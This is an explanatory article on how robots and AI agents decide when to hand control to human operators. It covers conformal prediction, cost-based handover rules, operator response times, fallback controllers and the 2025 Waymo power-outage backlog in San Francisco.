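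A guarantee about the options extends to completed tasks only if the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the choice. The experiments tested on real robots whether the choice could be carried out. They did not test whether people choose correctly, because the researchers assumed faithful answers and, in the sorting task below, simulated the person's preferences. The person helped by choosing an option and did not have to control the robot.

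| Real robot | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Completed without help | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 92% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% |

In the kitchen, the plans met the target, but the completed tasks fell nine points short because the robot couldn't always carry out a correct plan. The sorting robot nearly doubled its success rate, but it had to request an answer in more than nine of ten trials.

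The guarantee still holds with a weaker LLM, but the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their LLM with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two answers over the first two, KnowNo's plans in the kitchen scenarios still met the target, but the share of scenarios with a request for help rose from 67% to 86%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduced the number of requests in its experiments by fine-tuning the LLM so that fewer options remain after calibration.

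### Robots that may fail at the chosen action

KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover failures of the robot's movements. SayCan, an earlier planner, took such failures into account by combining an LLM's preference for each skill with a learned estimate of whether the skill would work in the current state (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) accounts for feasibility in the conformal step. The robot's policy samples ten action sequences, and a world model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and assesses which fit the instruction, with "none of the above" always included as an option. If one result remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements.

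The researchers calibrated the system on 80 scene-instruction pairs for a target of 85%, and tested it in simulation and on a real Franka arm. When the task was to put a cup in a bin, people used a hand controller to operate the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to intervene and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request. On a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because a clarifying question counted as only one step.

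A correct request for help counts towards the 85%, so that figure is not the robot's own success rate. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do. A world model violates this assumption if it predicts success for an action that would fail, and so does a vision-language model if it misdescribes a correct prediction.

An operator may care most about how often the task fails even when the robot can ask for help. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate directly for this failure rate. Their policy looks up similar expert demonstrations before each action, and a small network predicts how far the chosen action is from what an expert would do. If the predicted difference exceeds a threshold, the robot asks an expert for the action.

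The researchers test K candidate thresholds by running the whole system, expert included, on N calibration tasks. For each threshold they count the failures and compute:

p = P(Binomial(N, ε) ≤ observed failures)

Here ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. A small p means that so few failures would be unlikely if the true rate were ε. A threshold passes if p is at most δ/K, where δ is the accepted chance of approving any threshold that is too risky and K is the number of candidate thresholds. Dividing by K accounts for the chance that one of many candidates passes by luck. The system uses the passing threshold that led to the fewest requests.

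This test can be hard to pass. With 50 tasks, ten candidates, and both ε and δ at 10%, a threshold passes only if no task fails. One failure gives a p-value of 3.4%, above the 1% limit.

Liu and colleagues tested three policies on four sets of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. The success rate reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in the other it was 78.9% against a target of 80%. Some targets were low, however. On the longest tasks, the policy π₀-FAST had a target of 40% and reached 42.7%, although it triggered a help request at 66% of its decision points. The expert that provided the help was another trained policy, not a person.

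Using the threshold to time requests for help raised the success rate more than random timing did. Across the four sets of tasks, π₀-FAST succeeded in an average of 62.8% of runs without help, 65.5% with help requested at random moments, and 72.0% with help requested equally often at moments chosen by the learned score.

### Keeping the threshold valid

The same system stores the expert's corrections as new demonstrations, which changes the robot's behaviour even though its networks stay the same. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the calibration on fresh tasks after every update, and divide δ among the planned rounds. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate after their policy has learned from corrections. Recalibrating takes little effort in a simulator, but in a hospital, testing ten candidate thresholds on 50 deliveries each would take 500 deliveries after every update, all with an operator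 standing by.

Developers can adjust the threshold for a change if they can bound its effect in advance. If a change can raise a run's highest score by at most 0.1, adding 0.1 to the threshold preserves the false-alarm guarantee, though the higher threshold misses more failures. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* makes this kind of adjustment for shifts caused by the agents' own updated margins. The adjustment is harder to make for a wet floor, because nobody knows how far the score might rise. *SAFECAST* instead changes the training and calibration runs, which can help only if those runs resemble the later conditions.

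Online conformal prediction drops the same-distribution assumption and adjusts the threshold after each result. For false alarms, a simple rule is:

new threshold = old threshold + γ · (e − α)

Here e is 1 after a false alarm and 0 after a successful run without one, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.1 and α = 5%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.095, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out at one false alarm in every 20 successful runs, so the long-run false alarm rate approaches 5% even if conditions change.

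This rule requires someone to determine whether each alarm was false. The logs don't show this once an operator has taken over, though a later audit might estimate how many were. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online conformal prediction to feedback that arrives only some of the time. Its method, ConformalDAgger, also collects more expert feedback when it detects that the expert's behaviour has changed. The error rate still reaches its target only as a long-run average, so the first deliveries on a wet floor could cause many false alarms before the threshold adjusts.

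## When is handing over better than carrying on?

A threshold can hold false alarms to 5% and still produce requests that aren't worth making. A request's value depends on how much a failure costs, how much the help costs, and how far the help improves the robot's chances. The robot should hand over when:

expected loss from continuing > cost of help + expected loss after help

Suppose a failed delivery counts as a loss of 100 units, and the hospital robot has a 20% chance of failing if it carries on alone but a 5% chance if the operator takes over. Carrying on has an expected loss of 20. If asking for help adds a loss of 10, handing over has an expected loss of 10 + 5 = 15, so the robot should ask. If asking adds a loss of 20, handing over has an expected loss of 25, so the robot should carry on.

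The robot's confidence alone therefore doesn't determine whether it should hand over. If the door to ward 6 is locked, the robot may be 95% likely to fail, but an operator steering it would fail just as often, so a takeover wouldn't help. A robot with a 98% chance of success should still hand over if a failure could injure a patient, with a loss of 10,000 units, and the operator would halve the risk. The takeover then prevents an average loss of 100 units, far more than the 20 units it adds.

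A fixed threshold is correct only for certain costs of failure and help. The hospital robot's 85% threshold, for example, is correct if a failure costs 100, help costs 15 and the operator always succeeds.

### How much help improves the odds

Some methods assume that human help is perfect. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant to ask people questions. In one version, the training loss penalizes acting wrongly without asking and interrupting the person, but not errors after the person has answered.

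Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, allow for wrong answers. Their simulated robot has failed to pick up or place an object and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, the wrong one costs 11, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

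acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting cost the same when the robot's probability of being right, p, is 0.588. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7.0. At 80% it should act, since acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold depends on the cost of a question. It is 0.82 if a question costs 1 unit, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

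Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models this choice, with a script in place of the person. None properly adjusted its requests to the penalty for asking. Three asked in every episode, whatever the penalty, and another asked in only 19–29% of episodes. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right, so Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit penalties.

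The robot's own sensors may also be a better source of help than a person when asking a question carries a high penalty. A small classifier identified the cause of failed grasps from force-sensor data in 98.6% of cases, compared with 54.5% for the best image classifier. When the penalty for a question was 6 units or more, providing a text summary of the force data was the best choice for four of the six models.

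Even correct help can fail. One model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% when the script described what a bystander might see instead of naming a cause from the robot's list. Direct control does not always help either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52–70% of cases, according to a reference estimate of each action's value. These figures compare single actions, so they may understate the benefit of a whole takeover.

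### How earlier methods priced a person's time

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, had the robot decide before each attempt whether a person should drive. A demonstration cost 1 unit and a failure cost 5, both standing for human time. The robot chose the controller with the lowest estimated cost:

estimated cost = 5 · (1 − p − α·σ) + 1 if a person drives

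Here p is the controller's predicted chance of success, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. The researchers assumed that the person always succeeds, so asking always cost 1, and the robot acted alone whenever p + α·σ was at least 80%. Adding the uncertainty makes the robot try its policy where it has little experience, which helps a policy that is still learning. A frozen policy would not learn from these attempts, so the robot would carry on where the prediction is least reliable and gain nothing from it.

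In the real-world test, a Turtlebot tried to drive through a partly closed door 400 times, and a person took the controls when asked. It used 142 demonstrations and failed 60 times, for a total cost of 442. A robot given 142 demonstrations at the start failed 75 times, for a total cost of 517. The researchers ran each method only once. In simulation, their method did clearly better at pushing blocks, but on an easier navigation task, giving 130 demonstrations at the start worked slightly better.

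Rigter and colleagues charged the same amount for every demonstration. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, priced the interruption separately:

burden = L · C + D

The operator's burden is C × L + D, where C is the number of switches between robot and person in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, an operator who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 220, while one who takes over twice for ten actions each has a burden of 60.

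LazyDAgger therefore aims for fewer, longer takeovers. The robot hands over control when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's. It takes control back only when the actual difference falls below a lower limit, which stops control from passing rapidly back and forth. In a test with a frozen policy, a real two-armed robot smoothed, aligned and folded cloth, and a person chose its actions on a screen during takeovers. LazyDAgger completed eight of ten trials with 21 switches, while SafeDAgger, an earlier method that uses the same limit for handing over and taking back control, completed two with 53. The person performed more actions with LazyDAgger (43 instead of 34), but still had a lower burden if a switch took longer than about 0.3 actions. In LazyDAgger's two failed trials, the robot did not hand over control when it needed help.

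The same group's *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the price with a target rate of requests for help. The robot requests help when a state is unfamiliar or risky, meaning that its predicted chance of reaching the goal is low. The user chooses what share of time steps may trigger a request, such as 1%, and the algorithm sets the thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk so that 1% of past states exceed each one. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, unfamiliar states triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risky ones in 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice the 1% target.

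Ten people used the system to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and the players found 33 pairs instead of 21. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the trained policy completed 12 of 15 trials alone and all 15 when a person could take over.

A budget for help requests limits the demand on the operator's time but doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. With a 1% budget, the robot requests help in the riskiest 1% of states, whether the chance of failure in them is 2% or 60%.

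### Replaying a failure with a different response

To apply the cost rule, developers need to know how the same run would have ended with and without intervention. Sun and colleagues restored simulator states to measure how often their policy would succeed without help, and found that most of the CALL head's requests were probably unnecessary. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, also restored saved states, but tried different responses from each one.

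The researchers ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tabletop tasks in LIBERO and in LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions. They saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every eight or ten steps. From a saved state, they then tried two responses:

- **Continue:** the policy carries on.
- **Recover:** the arm follows a fixed script before the policy resumes. It freezes, in some cases lowers and opens its gripper, and then pulls back.

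Each new run, called a branch, ended when the robot succeeded or reached the original limit of 220 steps. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ, so a run that had failed could succeed when the policy continued from the same state. The study included 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches.

The recoverability horizon is the latest saved moment at which at least one available response is likely enough to succeed:

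horizon = latest t at which the best response's chance of success ≥ τ

The main results use τ = 50%. The researchers ran four branches per response at each moment they tested, and 16 if the result was close to the limit. They used a cautious estimate of the success rate, the lower quartile of a Bayesian distribution. Passing requires at least three successes in four branches, or ten in 16.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these failures had a saved moment from which continuing was likely enough to succeed. Adding a scripted recovery raised the number to 34. In the 13 failures that either response could recover on its own, the last recoverable moment came a median of 40 steps later with the script than with continuing. Whether an alarm comes too late therefore depends on what the robot can do in response. Neither response could recover the other 32 failures from any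 saved moment, though a different one, such as a person taking control, might have recovered some of them.

The script did not always recover more failures than continuing. For π0.5, continuing alone and the script alone could each recover 25 of 55 failures. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding strong noise to its actions, continuing could recover 51 of 87 failures and the script 41.

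These comparisons depend on restoring each state accurately. The researchers replayed 3,000 saved states, and the arm followed its recorded path exactly every time. They also repeated the analysis for 20 failures with 32 branches at every moment, and none changed between recoverable and unrecoverable.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm during a recoverable failure can still be a bad investment if the same detector also interrupts many good runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out the balance for a simple response, in which the robot stops, somebody or something resets the task, and the robot tries again. Alarms pay for themselves only if the false-alarm rate is below:

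f* = p/(1 − p) · d · S/F

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures detected, S is the saving from each detection, and F is the loss from each false alarm. S and F are measured in resets.

Suppose 10% of runs fail, the robot detects 80% of failures, each detection saves 0.5 resets, and each false alarm adds 2. In 1,000 runs, the robot detects 80 of the 100 failures and saves 40 resets. Twenty false alarms among the 900 good runs would add 40 resets and cancel the saving, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 20/900, or about 2.2%.

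The full formula calculates S and F from the robot's logs:

S = c · (T_f − t_d)

F = 1 + c · (t_fa − T_s) + C_never

The cost of one time step is c. A failed run lasts T_f steps, and the alarm comes at step t_d. A false alarm comes at step t_fa of a run that would have succeeded at step T_s. If the robot never intervenes, the expected cost of completing a task is C_never, which includes the new attempt after the reset. The researchers assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset.

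S is small because a failed run needs a reset whether or not the robot stops it early, so a detection saves only the time left in the run. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. The table applies the formula to a simple detector that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time. The researchers had tuned it for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| On LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
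|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Saving per detection, in resets | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Cost per false alarm, in resets | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would help only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. The real detector raised the number of resets per completed OpenVLA-OFT task from about 0.30 to 0.38, so carrying on would have been better than acting on its alarms.

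None of the four types of detector tested on the two policies reliably reduced the cost, although standard measures of accuracy and timing had been favourable in 61 of 75 comparisons. These measures can be misleading because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

Choosing the thresholds for the lowest cost did not change the result. In five of eight combinations of detector and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new runs. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not clearly beat leaving the robot alone.

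Alarms are more useful when the policy fails often. A detector modelled on *SAFE* saved the equivalent of 0.04 resets per completed task on a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs.

### Physical harm and skilled operators

These rates apply to stop-and-reset in a simulator. All 262 failures were timeouts, and the cost model included no damage. The researchers chose the costs themselves, tested only one scripted recovery, and never had an operator take over.

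Handing over would become the better choice if failures also caused even modest damage. If each OpenVLA-OFT failure caused damage equivalent to five resets, and every detection prevented it, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 35%. Damage equivalent to only 0.6 resets per failure would be enough to justify the detector's actual rate of 7.25%. The alarm would have to come before the damage, but the average alarm in a failed run came at step 133 of 220, when an object might already have fallen.

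A skilled operator could make false alarms less disruptive. In the example with a break-even rate of 2.2%, suppose the operator glances at the camera picture and lets the robot continue, making a false alarm equivalent to 0.2 resets instead of 2. The break-even rate then rises to 22%. It rises further if the operator can also take over and complete a failing delivery, because that avoids the reset. Slow responses reduce these gains because the robot is idle while it waits.

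Operators can also spoil runs that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, counted both effects for AI agents built on language models. In one set of question-answering tasks, intervention rescued 7 runs and disrupted 11 that would have succeeded. If r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and b is the share of good runs that it spoils, it increases the number of successes only when:

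p · r > (1 − p) · b

For example, if an operator rescues 60% of failing runs and spoils 5% of good ones, handing over every run prevents more failures than it causes when more than about 8% of runs would otherwise fail. A detector that leaves most good runs with the controller lowers this threshold.

### Learning when help is useful

Recent methods train the robot to decide when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a score to predict when a person would intervene. Training raises the score for robot actions that differ from the expert's and lowers it for the expert's own actions. The robot asks for help less often as its policy improves. The paper reports that, in driving and grid-world simulators, the method improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

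A difference from the expert is not always worth correcting, however. The ThriftyDAgger paper points out that the robot's action can differ a lot from the expert's without doing harm while the gripper moves through free space, but precision matters when the gripper closes on an object. A score trained only on differences may treat both cases alike.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the cost rule by training on what happened after people helped. Its network learns from 134 simulated exploration runs to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after a person intervenes. The system learns when to ask through offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data. An alert is rewarded if the person's help leads to newly explored ground, and penalised if the help achieves nothing or the robot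 makes progress without it.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. When they decided it needed help, they placed waypoints for it to follow. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, one for each type of alert.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
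|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned alerts led to significantly more exploration and a lower workload than either alternative. The robot navigated with conventional software instead of a learned policy, so only the alert system was new.

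A robot that makes progress after alerting an operator might have freed itself without help. Jiang and colleagues tested for this in simulation by replaying 40 states with and without an intervention from a model of human operators. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with the intervention. Their reward doesn't account for how long the operator spends helping, so an intervention that opens up the same area earns the same reward whether it takes ten seconds or two minutes.

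## What happens between the alarm and a person taking control?

The Spot robot in the study by Jiang and colleagues could stand still until its supervisor had time for it. A robot that is moving towards a hazard needs help sooner, and a handover prevents the harm only if:

detection delay + operator response + correction < time to harm

The detection delay runs from the first sign of trouble to the alarm. The operator's response time runs from the alarm to the first command, and the correction time runs from that command until the robot is out of danger.

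Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a flight of stairs 6 m away, which it will reach in 4 seconds. If the failure predictor takes 1 second to raise the alarm and the operator takes another 8 seconds to respond, the robot reaches the stairs 5 seconds before the first command arrives, so it has to brake without waiting for the operator. If braking slows it by 1 m/s every second, it needs 1.1 m to stop and must start braking within 3.25 seconds. Once it has stopped, it can wait for the operator, however long the response takes.

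Developers can also lengthen the time to harm. If detection takes 1 second, the response 8 and the correction 1, the total is 10 seconds. The operator can then intervene in time only if the robot moves more slowly than 0.6 m/s or starts to detect the problem more than 15 m from the stairs. An accurate detector may still be too slow. The vision-language model in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average, which is longer than all three steps combined.

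The network usually accounts for little of the delay. *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo's description of its robotaxi service's remote staff, gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The hospital robot moves less than 40 cm in that time. Delay matters more when a person steers continuously, because the pictures they see are slightly old and their corrections arrive late. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

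### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping suits the hospital robot because it stays upright without power and people can walk around it. Where it stops still matters, since a robot in a lift doorway may hold up a patient on a trolley.

A drone falls if it switches off its motors. It can hover instead, but only while its battery lasts. If it has three minutes of power left and needs one minute to land, it can wait at most two minutes for an operator before it must land by itself. A two-legged humanoid robot constantly adjusts its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall too. It needs a separate balance controller that can hold it up or lower it to the ground.

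A car that stops in its lane stays upright, but it blocks traffic and another car may hit it from behind. Self-driving cars therefore aim for a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over to the side of the road. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven self-driving companies, and several replied that their cars do this if they cannot reach remote staff in time. The office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. That may be hard in the situations that make a car ask for help.

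### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001), builds the fallback into the control software. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

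In a robot, the learned policy can serve as the complex controller. Engineers work out the recoverable set, R, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. The switch then applies a rule at each check:

use the policy's action only if every state it could lead to before the next check is in R

The hospital robot's simple controller might only brake. R then contains the states in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s², the braking distance is 1.125 m. If the switch checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 15 cm between checks, so braking has to start when the obstacle is about 1.28 m away.

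This switch works even when the policy's confidence and the failure predictor's score are both wrong, because it uses neither. But it depends on sensors that detect the obstacle and on a correct model of the brakes. If the wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 2.25 m to stop, and a switch set for dry floors acts too late. The simple controller prevents only the harms its designers defined, and it won't deliver the medicines.

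The more recent *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast detector for unusual observations with a slower language model that chooses between several fallbacks. While the language model is working, the planner allows only movements that keep all the candidate fallbacks possible. The group developed this method for fast-moving robots such as drones. It could also cover the time an operator takes to respond, but a person's response time is much harder to bound.

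### How quickly and how well people take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated cars, where the driver is already sitting at the controls. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car at 70 mph, with no emergency or time pressure. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. If developers allowed only the median time, about half the takeovers would come too late, so they need to plan for the slowest responses.

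Drivers may still steer badly after taking the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, another driving-simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. For the hospital robot, the operator's first half-minute of steering past the beds could therefore be the riskiest part of the delivery.

A remote operator may need even longer. Waymo's staff don't watch the cars continuously, so when a request arrives they first have to work out where the car is and what is happening around it. The 8 seconds in the example could easily be too short.

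People answer fewer alarms when many are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were real. In the earlier example of 1,000 deliveries, FIPER's stricter rule raised 406 alarms, of which 91 (22%) were real. An operator who answered 22% of these alarms at random would help with only about 20 of the 100 failures. Sending a camera picture with each alarm should improve on this, because the operator can see which alarms look serious.

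People also adjust their help to their opinion of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people stood beside a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person supervised 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the correct hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the other half.

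People tended to withhold corrections that the poor robot needed, and were more likely to give the good robot corrections that it didn't need. The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason for the withheld corrections is effort, since the poor robot needed 48 corrections in 64 attempts. The arm followed scripted paths instead of a learned policy. Participants also watched it throughout, so the study measured their judgement and not their response after inattention. Even so, the result suggests that people may not help the robot that needs help most.

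Some takeovers make things worse. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots in 16 real search-and-rescue missions. In interviews, the operators said they went from managing the robots closely to trusting their autonomy. One recalled a separate run in a cave, where the operators lost confidence in the robots and did more harm than good by intervening.

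### Whether a confidence report improves the operator's choices

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether operators make better choices when they know how confident the robot is. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course while it drove itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task.

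Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, these reports were based on 100 simulated runs of the robot's policy, while others received randomly chosen reports. All participants also did some tasks without a report. The policy was a computed solution to the grid and was not learned from data.

Informed reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports in a comparison of 904 tasks. The researchers call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Reported trust in the robot rose slightly, but not significantly.

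Part of the reduction came with a rise in aborted tasks, which may have been sensible. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. Ignoring the penalty for manual moves, aborting was the better choice once the chance of failure exceeded 60%. Participants who drove the robot by hand across all 30 squares also lost about 3 points, so a complete takeover scored hardly more than aborting. A hospital would value the takeover much more than an abort, because it still needs its medicines delivered.

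To measure who was in control, the researchers used:

control proportion = (robot's actions − person's actions) / (robot's actions + person's actions)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person 6, the result is 0.6. People drove more themselves when the reported confidence was "bad" or "very bad", and let the robot drive more when it was "fair" or better. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. A robot that wrongly reports high confidence can therefore make people less likely to take over when they need to.

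The study covers only reports given before a task to people who were already paying attention. In the same group's later demonstrations with the Jackal robot, the reports were updated during the run, but there was one supervisor and no comparison group.

### When many robots share an operator

The response times so far apply only when the operator is free. Suppose 20 hospital robots each request help three times an hour, and each request takes one minute to handle. The requests fill the operator's hour, leaving no time for breaks or for a difficult case. If all 20 robots request help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes.

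Waiting begins well before the hour is full, because some requests arrive while the operator is busy with another. If one-minute requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, the average wait is:

average wait = ρ / (2 · (1 − ρ)) × 1 minute

ρ is the share of the operator's time spent on requests. At 30 requests an hour, ρ is 0.5 and a robot waits 30 seconds on average. At 48 requests an hour the average wait is 2 minutes, and at 54 it is 4.5 minutes. With only 20 robots, the waits are shorter because a robot already in the queue sends no new requests.

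A larger team helps when requests are independent, since one operator is likely to be free while another is busy, but it doesn't help when one event affects every robot. If 200 robots need help at once and there are ten operators, the last robot still waits 19 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, affecting much of Waymo's fleet there. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before they cross. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to congestion.

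The overload built up gradually. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors that the cars handled the early stages without many problems. As the outage lasted into the evening, they met more dark signals and sent more requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from the supervisors' hearing in March that more than 1,500 cars stood still for two minutes or longer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the 1,500 figure probably counts some cars more than once.

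The cars' fallback was to stop and wait, often at an intersection or in a traffic lane. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that as a result, workers had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times, an ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The fire and ambulance services also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

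Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The staffing figures support his view. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request takes a minute, they can answer 1.4 requests per car per hour. At that rate, if 1,000 cars in San Francisco had asked for help at once and all 70 agents had handled only those requests, the last car would have waited about 14 minutes. The real waits may have been longer or shorter. SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

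Many of the requests may have been false alarms, since the cars already had a rule for dark traffic signals. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo points out that people can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

More staff would have shortened the queue, but Waymo also changed when its cars request help. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Jain as explaining that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so the cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic signals. This prevents the surge in requests, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had added as a precaution. The change addresses only power outages, and a flood or an earthquake may cause the next surge.

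Two other problems would remain even with enough staff. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection can't hand over control to anyone. Stalled robotaxis blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

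### How often cars ask, and whether the answer is right

The power cut was an extreme case, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff normally help their cars. By Waymo's figures, seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. The agents can therefore spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, and probably spend much less because they also have to be free when requests arrive.

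A remote agent can answer quickly but incorrectly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

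The first part of the handover worked, because the car detected its uncertainty, stopped in time and asked a relevant question. The handover failed when the agent gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. All seven companies later assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. To do that here, the car would have had to rely on its own cameras over the agent, but it had presumably asked because it was uncertain about what the cameras showed.

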